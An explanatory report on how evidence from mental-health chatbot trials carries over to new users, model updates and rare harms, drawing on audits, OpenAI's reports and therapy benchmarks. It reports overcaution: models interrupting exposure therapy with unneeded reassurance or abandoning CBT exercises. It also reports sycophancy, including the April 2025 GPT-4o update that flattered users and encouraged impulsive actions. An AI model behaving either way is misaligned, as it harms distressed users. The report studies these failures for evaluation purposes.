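This can mislead anyone who reweights a trial by severity. Suppose a chatbot with a nurse lowers scores by 2 points in mild depression and 4 points in severe depression. Half the trial's participants have mild depression and half have severe depression, so the average benefit is 3 points. An insurer then offers the chatbot without the nurse to members, 80% of whom have severe depression. Reweighting the trial predicts a benefit of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6 points. If the chatbot alone lowers scores by 2 points in both groups, the true benefit is 2 points. Reweighting moves the estimate further from the truth because the extra benefit in severe depression depended on the nurse.

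### Different users, less use and less support

Reweighting can correct for differences between trial participants and new users if the trial included people like the new users and recorded the characteristics that modify the effect. Severity and age are easy to record, and although motivation is harder, a trial could ask people before treatment how much time they intend to spend on the programme. REEACT's participants had an average PHQ-9 score of 16.7, so an analyst would need to reweight its result for a clinic with milder cases.

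Differences between trial participants and the public explain only part of the drop in use. If the public uses a chatbot less because fewer people are motivated, reweighting can account for the drop, provided the trial measured motivation. Reweighting can't account for a drop that occurs because the public doesn't receive a questionnaire every two weeks, since everyone in the trial received them. To account for that drop, the company needs data on use in the new setting and an estimate of how use affects recovery.

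The fourfold gap between studies and ordinary use gives a rough idea of how much benefit could be lost. In the earlier mediator example, the chatbot's benefit was 2.4 points when 60% of users completed the exercises. If completion fell to a quarter of that, to 15%, the benefit would be 0.6 points by the same calculation. The true loss could be smaller if a few exercises help almost as much as the full set, as may have been the case in the MoodGYM comparison.

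A company would undo the randomisation if it took only the trial participants who used the chatbot as little as the public does and compared them with the whole control group. Use happens after treatment begins, and people may have stopped because they recovered or because they got too ill to continue.

Weighting participants cannot correct for less human support, because everyone in the treatment group had that support. A trial that randomly assigned people to the chatbot with or without a nurse could measure the difference. Without such a trial, the company could subtract the 0.8 points that guidance added in internet therapy, but that figure averages programmes with different kinds of helper and is probably too small for severely depressed users.

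The three causes overlap. A nurse's phone calls increase use, and they may matter most to people with severe depression, so adding up separate estimates of the loss from each cause could count some of it twice. Good support can also keep a treatment effective outside research. *Culturally Adapted Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Hong Kong People* cites a meta-analysis that found guided internet therapy effective for depression in routine care.

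### Whether generative chatbots keep their users

One reply to this record is that people abandon computerised courses because they are dull, and that a chatbot that answers them personally will hold their interest. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) says that generative chatbots keep users engaged by responding to their emotions and individual needs. *A Paradigm Shift in Progress* (Torous and Cipriani, 2025) contrasts the disappointing uptake of mental-health apps with the many people who already seek support from AI chatbots that were not designed to give it. It adds that much about patients' engagement remains unknown.

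Data from ordinary use are available for Ash, the Slingshot AI chatbot that chooses among several families of therapeutic technique. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 305 American adults who used Ash between May and September 2025. This appears to be the 299-person study with a slightly different count. Participants spent an average of nine hours with Ash over ten weeks, compared with a little over six hours over eight weeks for Therabot's users. The share who held at least one conversation was 71% in weeks 5 and 6 and 43% in weeks 7 to 10.

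These figures are not comparable with the much lower 3.3%. A single conversation at any time in four weeks counted as use of Ash, whereas the app study counted only people who opened the app on one particular day. More importantly, Hull and colleagues started with 1,808 user records but included only people who had completed at least one follow-up questionnaire and met other criteria, so the results left out anyone who tried Ash once and quit. If none of the excluded people had come back, about 7% of all 1,808 would have still been talking to Ash in weeks 7 to 10. The real share is probably higher, but we can't tell from the study how much higher.

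Average use also fell among those who stayed, from about four hours in the first two weeks to under one hour in the last four. Of the people who stopped before week 6, 22% had already improved, so some of this decline may be harmless.

The study also differed from ordinary use in that participants answered questionnaires every two weeks and clinicians reviewed every conversation the safety system flagged. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot AI.

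Without a control group, it is hard to say whether Ash helped. Its users' average PHQ-9 score fell by 5.3 points in ten weeks, from 15.5 to 10.2. Hull and colleagues argue that this exceeds published estimates of spontaneous recovery and of the placebo effect of digital treatments. But in the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, people receiving usual care improved by 5.4 points, from 15.2 to 9.8, while people on waiting lists improved by only 1.2. Ash's estimated effect is therefore about zero if the comparison is usual care and about four points if it is a waiting list. More than a third of Ash's users took psychiatric medication and almost a quarter had psychotherapy, so a waiting list alone would be a poor guide to how they would have fared without Ash.

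Other evidence on engagement is mixed. The 93-app study included two early chatbots, Wysa and Woebot, whose users showed no distinct pattern of use, though both products relied mainly on written scripts at the time. Users had fewer exchanges with Woebot's later generative version than with its scripted one. In the ChatMind trial, more people completed their sessions with ordinary ChatGPT than with the chatbot built for therapy. Fluent conversation may keep people talking without helping them complete a course of treatment. Feng, Li and Wake (2026), in *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health*, reviewed 20 studies from the first two years after ChatGPT's release and noted a shortage of randomised trials.

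If generative chatbots are better at keeping people engaged, that is probably in large part because of how the underlying model converses. Engagement would then be less stable than it was for MoodGYM, whose pages stayed the same. A company that measured high engagement with one model would have to measure it again with the next.

### Language, culture and age

The trials of internet therapy provide little information about many of the people who might use a chatbot. Karyotaki and colleagues note that most took place in Western countries and that few included disadvantaged people who might struggle to use the internet. Only 4% of REEACT's participants were over 65. Ash's study admitted only English speakers in the United States; 82% of its participants were women and 84% were white.

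A fixed programme can still work after translation. *Evaluating the Translation Process of an Internet-Based Self-Help Intervention* describes a trial of the Norwegian version of MoodGYM, combined with a website about depression, among 163 students with elevated distress. Participants received no support or reminders, but the effect size compared with a waiting list was 0.63, or about three points if the standard deviation is five. In REEACT, the English version of MoodGYM showed no clear benefit at four months, which suggests that language was not the main obstacle. But the two trials differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of translation. The Norwegian participants were students, their comparison group was a waiting list, and only 53% of those given the programme remained at the end.

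Evidence from poorer countries is also fairly encouraging. Bockting and colleagues cite a meta-analysis to support their view that apps and scripted chatbots can treat common mental disorders there. Adapting a programme to another culture may still change the treatment itself, for instance by replacing examples or exercises, and the Hong Kong researchers ran a new randomised trial of their adapted programme.

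A translator can check every page of MoodGYM, but a generative chatbot composes new replies in each language, and its underlying model may write better, or recognise distress better, in some languages than in others. An English-language trial contains no Norwegian conversations to reweight. An update could also improve replies in English but worsen them in Norwegian, and testing the new version only in English would miss this. The QQ trial in China and the Rosie pilot in Spanish tested separate products, so they can't show how one chatbot's effect changes with language.

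Age raises a similar difficulty. Many young people ask chatbots about their mental health, but the Therabot and Ash studies enrolled only adults. Ash users who improved gradually averaged 44 years old, and those who did not respond averaged 39. The study had no control group, so the difference could mean that Ash works better for older people or that they would have improved more anyway. In either case, a company could not predict from these results how a 15-year-old would respond.

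## Measuring how a chatbot's answers change with its model

When a chatbot's model changes, its maker can put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare the replies. This takes days instead of months and needs no patients. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As Facchini recounts, they found large differences in how the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and computer code, and OpenAI never disclosed when or how it had updated the models. Another team later tested an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 for 18 biases that affect managers' decisions and got largely consistent answers. The amount of change seems to depend on the task, so health questions need their own tests.

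### Fifty patient questions

Pu and colleagues took 50 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service and put them to two models. They used GPT-5.3 through the API, ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, and GPT-5.4 through the API and ChatGPT. They asked each model each question three times by each route, always in a new conversation with no stored information about the user, and analysed 726 replies.

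| Average over replies | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Asks the patient for more information | 54% | 76% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| States a limit with "I can't" or "I cannot" | 10% | 6% | 1% | 42% | 25% |
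| Diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals added | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

The routes differed most in the form of the replies and how they engaged the patient. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's replies were about 40% longer than the API's, easier to read, and more likely to ask for details. With GPT-5.4, they were harder to read than the API's and less likely to ask for details. A researcher therefore can't measure the gap between the API and ChatGPT once and use it to correct tests of later models.

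The clinical content of the replies differed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that each reply added to what the patient had written. They measured the overlap between two replies by dividing the number of items in both by the number in at least one. If two replies each add six items and have four in common, the overlap is 4/8, or 50%.

The clinical content of two GPT-5.3 replies overlapped by 65.3% on average when both came by the same route, and by 61.5% when one came through the API and the other through ChatGPT. Most of the difference between replies was therefore the model's ordinary variation. The route added about four percentage points for GPT-5.3 and about three for GPT-5.4. The level of care that replies mentioned, from self-care to calling an ambulance, showed no clear difference between routes. Still, an average over 50 questions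 could hide a dangerous change in the answer to one of them.

The table also shows differences between the two models. In ChatGPT, 76% of replies asked for more information with GPT-5.3 and 52% with GPT-5.4. Pu and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, and they ran GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning and web search, so the model was not the only thing that changed.

Pu and colleagues collected the ChatGPT Health replies in August 2026, more than three months after the others. OpenAI announced no update to GPT-5.3 in between, but an unannounced one could have contributed to the differences. By August, ChatGPT had stopped offering GPT-5.4, so the researchers couldn't test the health mode with that model.

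The audit covered only the first reply in a conversation. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to test consumer health chatbots with simulated users. The chatbots gave stable answers to factual questions, which masked a tendency to agree with the user that emerged over several turns. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because of such flattery. In therapy, the tenth reply may matter more than the first, and an audit of opening questions could miss a change in later replies.

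### Separating a change from ordinary variation

The overlap figures show why testers need repeated runs. Without the two extra replies by each route, Pu and colleagues would have had nothing to compare the 61.5% with.

Testers also need to compare the old and new versions' answers to each question, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a company asks its chatbot about chest pain 100 times and about a mild cold 100 times. The old version recommends emergency care in 90 of the replies about chest pain and 10 of those about the cold. The new version recommends it in 60 and 40. Both versions recommend emergency care in half of all replies, but the new one is much worse. Comparing answers to the same question also makes small differences between versions easier to detect, because it removes differences between questions, some of which get long or cautious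 answers from any model.

The third precaution is to rerun the old version alongside the new one. Suppose that during Tern's trial, 80% of replies to hesitant users encouraged them to try an exercise, and with the new model 65% do. The company reruns the old version and now gets 70%. Only five of the 15 points can be attributed to the new model. The other ten come from something else, such as a new filter at the supplier or a change in the company's own test software. If the full 15-point drop reflects what users now receive, it still matters to anyone relying on the trial, but the rerun gives the company a better idea of where to look for the cause.

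### One snapshot a year apart

Facchini used a replicate of this kind to test whether a dated snapshot stays the same. The prompts presented a start-up's pitch, with the founder's name and university varied, and models had to output an amount to invest, a task unrelated to health. Facchini sent identical prompts to gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in September 2025 and September 2026, making 5,400 requests each time, and repeated the test five weeks later.

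| Effect on the amount invested (d) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The advantage for elite universities shrank over the year and then barely moved in five weeks, so the shrinkage looks like a real change. The advantage for women moved as much in five weeks as it had in a year, so ordinary variation could explain the change over the year. Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). None of the nine passed the strictest test individually, so the evidence that something changed is much stronger than the evidence that any particular effect did.

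The cause is also unclear, because OpenAI could have altered the model or the system around it, and the replies don't show which. Facchini's 2025 records lack the identifier that the supplier returns with each reply, so only the saved code shows which model the study requested.

A single replicate measures ordinary variation poorly. In the five weeks to October, the elite-university effect in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, though the model's name did not change, and this rise passed the strict test. In GPT-5.6 the effect halved, from 0.34 to 0.17. But it had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run alone, so Facchini attributes the later fall to the model's instability. A company that tested GPT-5.6 once before and once after an update could easily have attributed the change to the update.

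Facchini also compared four models with their successors. All of them favoured founders from elite universities, so a behaviour common to many models can persist when a model is replaced, but the size and form of the bias varied. DeepSeek's older model gave funded founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other funded founders. Its successor, tested a year later, gave them only €9,000 more, but the gap in the chance of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have recorded an improvement. A health chatbot's maker could make the same mistake by counting only harmful statements if a new model avoided them by refusing to help.

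### A reported silent update

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger change in a model whose name stayed the same. One AI model tried 11 styles of answering, GPT-4o judged the answers, and the software made winning styles more likely. Liu measured how strongly preferences learned on one type of task affected those learned on another, and counted values above 0.5 as strong. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.18, but eight runs in June with the same dated snapshot all gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

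A technical fault seems at least as likely. Liu reached GPT-4o through an intermediary, which could have sent the requests to a different model or failed to return the verdicts properly. The software chose styles partly at random, so even a judge with no preferences should have left small differences. We would expect exact zeros in every run if the software had stopped updating its preferences. Liu discarded another GPT-4o result as a data artefact because two of its measures were zero.

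On 27 June the strong effect returned when Liu used a different intermediary. OpenAI could have changed the model back, but a problem with the first service is a simpler explanation. Liu describes the second service as the official API in one passage but says elsewhere that the study did not attempt an official API replication. To investigate this single unexplained case, researchers would have needed to send the same requests through both intermediaries and directly to OpenAI on the same day.

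### Successive models on health tasks

Studies comparing several model generations on health tasks are small. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used pairs of prompts that present the same medical case as a patient's question and as a doctor's. AI graders, which often disagreed with one another, scored each reply from 0 to 4 on how much important information it left out. GPT-4o's replies to patients scored 0.82 points worse than its replies to doctors. With the later models, replies to doctors scored worse than replies to patients, by 0.52 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.27 points for GPT-5.4.

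This apparent reversal in whom the models help depends partly on blank replies. The newer models often returned nothing to the doctor's version, and a blank reply scored 4. Without the blanks, GPT-5.2 also served patients worse, by 0.41 points. Nearly all the blanks had used up the 2,048 tokens (fragments of words) that Gringras allowed for each reply. That limit may have suited GPT-4o better than its successors, so part of the apparent change may have come from the test. The result still matters for deployment, because a chatbot maker who kept the same limit after an update could also give users blank replies.

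In a comparison of two Gemini models, the newer one left out more, with an average score of 1.43 compared with 0.79. However, Gringras sampled the two sets of replies differently, which weakens the comparison. Gringras considers all these probes too small to establish a trend.

Developers also notice changes while building a product. In *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion*, Fraile Navarro and Peleg (2026) developed a chatbot that collects 41 items of information from people with back pain. They wrote seven drafts of its instructions with GPT-4o and then moved to GPT-5. Instructions that had produced the expected output stopped working or needed further tuning. With one prompt, GPT-4o was "friendly enough" but GPT-5.1 was "too friendly". These observations are informal, and they did not count how often the instructions failed.

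Their experience suggests that a maker who replaces the model will often rewrite the instructions too, changing two layers of the configuration at once. The maker should compare the old model under its old instructions with the new model under its new ones, because those are the products patients use. Testing the new model with the old instructions as well would help explain any difference.

When a user told the questionnaire chatbot about some trouble falling asleep, it inferred the answer "somewhat" and also filled in a related question about sleep. If a trial collected PHQ-9 answers this way and a new model interpreted the same words as more severe, average scores would rise even though nobody felt worse. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the trial's outcomes with a fixed form.

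### Pinning a snapshot and losing it

Fraile Navarro and Peleg advise developers to pin the model by requesting a dated snapshot, and to retest if they suspect an unannounced update. Pinning keeps the model the same throughout a trial. It also lets developers choose when to switch to a new model and keeps the old one available for comparison.

Pinning a model does not fix the whole configuration. Of the suppliers whose documents Facchini examined, only Anthropic promised without restrictions that a pinned model would stay the same, but the promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Users of the consumer apps may not know which version they have. Gorijavolu and colleagues found that the consumer products they tested changed without traceable version identifiers, which prevented reliable replication.

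Pinning ends when the supplier retires the snapshot. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and warns customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. After the retirement date, Anthropic rejects requests to the model. OpenAI notifies affected customers by email and in its documentation, and a deprecated model keeps working until its shutdown date. Facchini collected the stated notice periods on 29 October 2026:

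| Supplier or host | Generally available models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised variants, about 2 weeks for previews |
| Mistral | 6 months | 1 month |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None listed |
| Google | No stated minimum | 2 weeks for previews |
| Together AI, which hosts other companies' models | 2 to 3 weeks | 3 days when it redirects requests to another model |

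A model may stay available much longer than its notice period. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and says it will not retire the model for at least a year. But a chatbot's maker can run the old and new models side by side only between the new one's release and the old one's shutdown. After that, the maker can regrade the replies it saved, but it can't test the old model on new questions or see how that model would have continued a conversation. A maker expecting a shutdown should therefore save many repeated replies, including whole conversations, while the old model still runs.

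Model retirement also affects the studies in this section. Fraile Navarro and Peleg pinned gpt-5-2025-08-07, which shuts down on 11 December. Pu and colleagues finished collecting their API replies on 22 April, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the name they used for GPT-5.3 in a notice dated 8 May. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement deprives researchers of models they need for continuing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the models' weights and hopes to make past models available again, but that doesn't help a company whose comparison is due this month.

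### Changed answers and patients' health

The researchers in the studies above compared replies but did not track the health of people who received them. Pu and colleagues used questions from patients, who never saw the answers. Gringras describes the IatroBench scores as judgements of what the replies contained, not observations of injury.

A difference between models can nearly disappear when people use them, as GPT-4o's advantage over Llama 3 did in the British trial with invented medical cases. In therapy, a small difference could instead grow, because a slightly less persistent chatbot might lose more users each week. If Tern's new model asks fewer questions, some users may find it less tiring and do more exercises, while others may feel ignored and leave. Comparing the models' replies would show the drop in questions, but the company would need data from users to learn whether their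 depression improved more or less as a result.

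## Harm: why safety evidence is harder to carry over than benefit

A trial large enough to show a chatbot's benefit may be too small to reveal a rare harm. Even if no cases occur in the trial, the harm could still be possible, and simple arithmetic can show how high the risk might be. That risk could be even higher after the model changes.

### How many people it takes

If none of the 106 people assigned to Therabot had suffered a particular harm, the trial could have ruled out only risks above about 2.8%, by the usual 95% standard. With a true risk of 2.8%, a group that size would still have about a 5% chance of showing no cases (0.972^106 ≈ 0.05). Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. If n people show no cases, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n.

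To rule out a risk of harm above 1 in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 people with no cases among them. If one case occurs, they need about 4,700. Finding out whether a new version is more harmful than the old one takes far more people. The sample sizes below give an 80% chance of detecting each change, assuming that PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of five points.

| Change from the old version to the new | People needed in each group |
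|---|---|
| Benefit falls by one PHQ-9 point | 390 |
| Share of users who get clearly worse rises from 5% to 10% | 430 |
| Risk of a harm rises from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| Risk of a harm rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |

So a trial can check for common harms, such as worsening depression, at little extra cost. The last comparison would need 47,000 people, more than 200 times as many as the Therabot trial recruited.

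A company could try to reach such numbers by counting everyone who has ever used its product. Suppose Tern has had 3,000 users without a serious event, but the first 1,000 used one model, the next 1,000 a second and the last 1,000 a third. That record fits a risk of 1 in 1,000 with all three models just as well as it fits no risk with the first two and a risk of 3 in 1,000 with the current one. To count all 3,000 users as evidence about the current model, the company has to assume that changing the model did not affect safety.

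Trials also tend to leave out the people most at risk. Campellone and colleagues' Woebot trial excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. This protects participants, but reweighting requires a trial to include every kind of target user, and this trial did not. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 50 people with suicidal plans and nobody else. A trial that excludes them will show no such harm, however many people it recruits. If an insurer's members use the chatbot and 5% of them have such plans, it will seriously harm 1 in 1,000 members.

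### What trials have recorded

An adverse event is any unwelcome medical event during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Campellone and colleagues looked for adverse events in participants' conversations with Woebot and at the study's assessments. They also counted messages that a classifier flagged as concerning, which were about as common with the generative version as with the scripted one. They found no serious or product-related event among the generative version's 81 users, but with so few users the risk could still be as high as 3.7%.

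Their review of the chatbot's replies seems to provide stronger evidence. None of the 2,207 replies broke the safety rules, though by the rule of three the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 740. At that rate, someone who received 260 replies, about the number of messages the average Therabot user sent, would have a 30% chance of getting at least one that broke the rules, if failures are independent.

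In the pilot by Graupensperger and colleagues, software screened conversations for signs of danger, and 10 of the 125 participants triggered an alert. Five alerts concerned possible harm to self, two harm to others and three harm from others. Clinicians read all ten conversations and found no suicidal thoughts and no reason to telephone anyone. False alarms were expected because the researchers had made the software sensitive and the pilot excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts. If the three cohorts were equal in size, only about 42 people used the last version of the chatbot, and finding no cases of harm among 42 people is consistent with a risk of up to 7%.

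Many studies have no procedure for finding harm. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of research on language models in mental health. In that review, 18% of studies of patient-facing tools had a protocol for detecting acute risks such as self-harm, and 16% screened the model's replies for harmful content. A study that reports no adverse events may therefore not have checked for them, though these figures do not show how many studies reported any.

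Carefully recording harms doesn't establish what caused them. Some people with severe depression attempt suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and when there are very few events, comparison with a control group provides little evidence about whether the chatbot contributed. If two attempts occurred in a trial with equal groups and the chatbot had no effect, there would be a one in four chance that both were in the chatbot group.

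### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a harmful update comes from ChatGPT, which many people use for emotional support although OpenAI did not design it as therapy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new version of GPT-4o that was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

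OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, which makes the model's replies more likely when they score well on several reward signals. For this update, the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Mohr and colleagues had warned in their work on health apps that changes can accumulate in this way.

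The update did well on most of OpenAI's checks before launch. Its results on automated tests of behaviour were generally good. OpenAI also routinely tests how its models answer questions about suicide and health, and it did not hold back the launch because of those results. Users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of people given a new version with those of people who are not.

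The doubts came from expert testers who had talked with the model. Some worried about its changed tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it prominently. Researchers using ordinary ChatGPT in a trial that week might therefore have given participants a different treatment for several days without knowing it.

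An A/B test normally assigns users to versions at random, so OpenAI had a direct comparison, which health chatbots usually lack. The result was misleading because the test measured whether people liked the replies. Tern's maker could make the same mistake by judging the new model on user satisfaction, since a person in despair may approve of a reply that agrees everything is hopeless. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

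ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the same account. If an update seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people, yet a test on 10,000 users would have a 90% chance of including no cases. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people the GPT-4o update harmed. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

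### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress and reported how much an update to GPT-5 on 3 October had improved the replies they received.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% (suicidal planning or intent) | 0.15% |
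| Fall in undesired replies in real use, from August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as judged by clinicians, from GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, August to October | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users. If the shares of users affected have stayed the same, about 1.5 million people a week now show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 700,000 show signs of psychosis or mania.

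The shares are uncertain because the signs are rare. Among 100,000 users, 0.07% is 70 people. A detector that found all 70 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other users would produce 999 false positives. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

OpenAI judged the replies against detailed descriptions of desired and undesired behaviour, which it wrote with help from mental-health experts. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The automated tests used AI graders and more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category.

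The clinicians' ratings support a real improvement, but its size is unclear. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The old model was bound to do poorly on them, so the gap is probably larger than users would notice. The figures for real use avoid this problem, but OpenAI does not give the rates behind them. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. None of the figures measures whether users came to less harm.

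The next update partly reversed the gains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November, reports that the share of unsafe replies was higher for GPT-5.1 Instant than for the October model on two tests. It rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania or delusions, and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. Results on self-harm improved slightly. OpenAI had scored the same October model about two percentage points lower on the first test a few weeks earlier, so the test itself could account for part of the change, but probably not all of it.

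Early measurements from real use suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant was slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance. OpenAI had little confidence in either result because the failures were rare and the A/B tests small. If OpenAI can't measure such changes precisely before a launch, a company with a few thousand users is very unlikely to manage it.

Later results are mostly favourable. OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could fail in long conversations, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training, together with short notes on earlier warning signs, improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It does not update estimates of how many users are in distress. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra matched or beat its predecessor,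 GPT-5.6 Sol, on all tests of difficult prompts and beat it in all six categories of tests for users under 18.

Independent results support part of this. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants released since May 2024, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide.

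A safer model does not guarantee a safer product. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, October 2026) reported that tests by the advocacy group Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on another part of the configuration, the alerts to parents, which can fail even if every reply from the model is good.

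### When caution interrupts therapy

Some treatments are designed to make people uncomfortable. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients recount a traumatic memory in detail and stay with the distress until it becomes more bearable. A therapist who keeps steering them away from the distress may reinforce the avoidance that the treatment is meant to overcome.

Suhas and colleagues tested four AI models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of this therapy. Three other models scored each reply from 0 to 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, meaning whether a therapist following the treatment would say it.

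| Model | Routine (12 scenarios) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The most common fault was interrupting patients as they recalled a memory. When a patient described being frozen in a car after a crash, the reference reply was only a request for a distress rating. Qwen's reply was a reassurance that she was safe in the room and a suggestion to take a slow breath. In 49 cases, Gemini responded as if the memory were a present emergency. One of those responses advised a patient recalling a hostage situation to follow the authorities' instructions. Most models scored almost perfectly on acknowledging distress, so a test of warmth would have missed these faults.

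The fall in the last column is weak evidence because it rests on only six scenarios, and a summary elsewhere in the paper lists Sonnet's score there as 0.33 instead of 0.72. An AI model also assigned the severity levels, and it placed the recalled hostage situation under imminent risk although the patient was in no present danger. The judges disagreed widely too. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average appropriateness score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90, apparently because GPT-5.4 often judged the replies as ordinary supportive conversation. No human clinicians scored the replies. The decline between routine and near-crisis scenarios rests on more cases, though only 12 of them were routine.

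A second test used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the model had to challenge an unhelpful thought and offer a more balanced one. All four models did well. The researchers then added statements such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" to 29 exercises. Sonnet's overall score fell from 0.96 to 0.84, mainly because it added questions about the user's safety. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 0.93 to 0.74, and it often left the exercise unfinished. Qwen and Gemini hardly changed.

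The scoring counts Sonnet's questions as interference, but many clinicians would want a chatbot to ask about safety after such a statement, especially if no therapist is present. Qwen and Gemini scored higher partly because they carried on with the exercise. They did well here but poorly in exposure therapy, which also suggests that a model's suitability depends on the treatment. If a maker offers both therapies, changing models could improve one and damage the other.

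Suhas and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training, which rewards models for reassuring people and directing them to sources of help. The explanation is plausible, but they compared four finished models that differ in many ways. To isolate the cause, researchers would need to test one model before and after safety training.

The conflict between safety and benefit matters even if its cause is uncertain. Suppose an update to Tern lowers the risk of serious harm from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 but interrupts so many exercises that the average benefit drops from three points to two. Someone has to decide whether sparing one person in 1,000 from serious harm justifies a one-point loss in average benefit. A maker who measured only safety would not know about the loss.

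### Whether to keep the tested version

Keeping the trial version can also harm people. A company that had just finished a trial on OpenAI's August 2025 model would have had evidence of benefit, but also good reason to replace the model once the October tests came out. Suppose Tern has 10,000 users, and the yearly risk of serious harm is 2 in 1,000 with the old model and 1 in 1,000 with the new one. Ten more people would then be seriously harmed for each year the update is delayed. Requiring a trial with 47,000 participants to prove the difference would in practice mean refusing the update.

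Newer models are usually safer in obvious crises, which is a good reason not to treat the old version as the safe default. But whether to update also depends on how bad the exceptions are. Suppose the old model's risk is 2 in 1,000, and four out of five updates halve it while the fifth triples it. The average risk after an update is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2 in 1,000, the same as before. The GPT-4o update and GPT-5.1 Instant show that setbacks happen, but not that they are this large or frequent.

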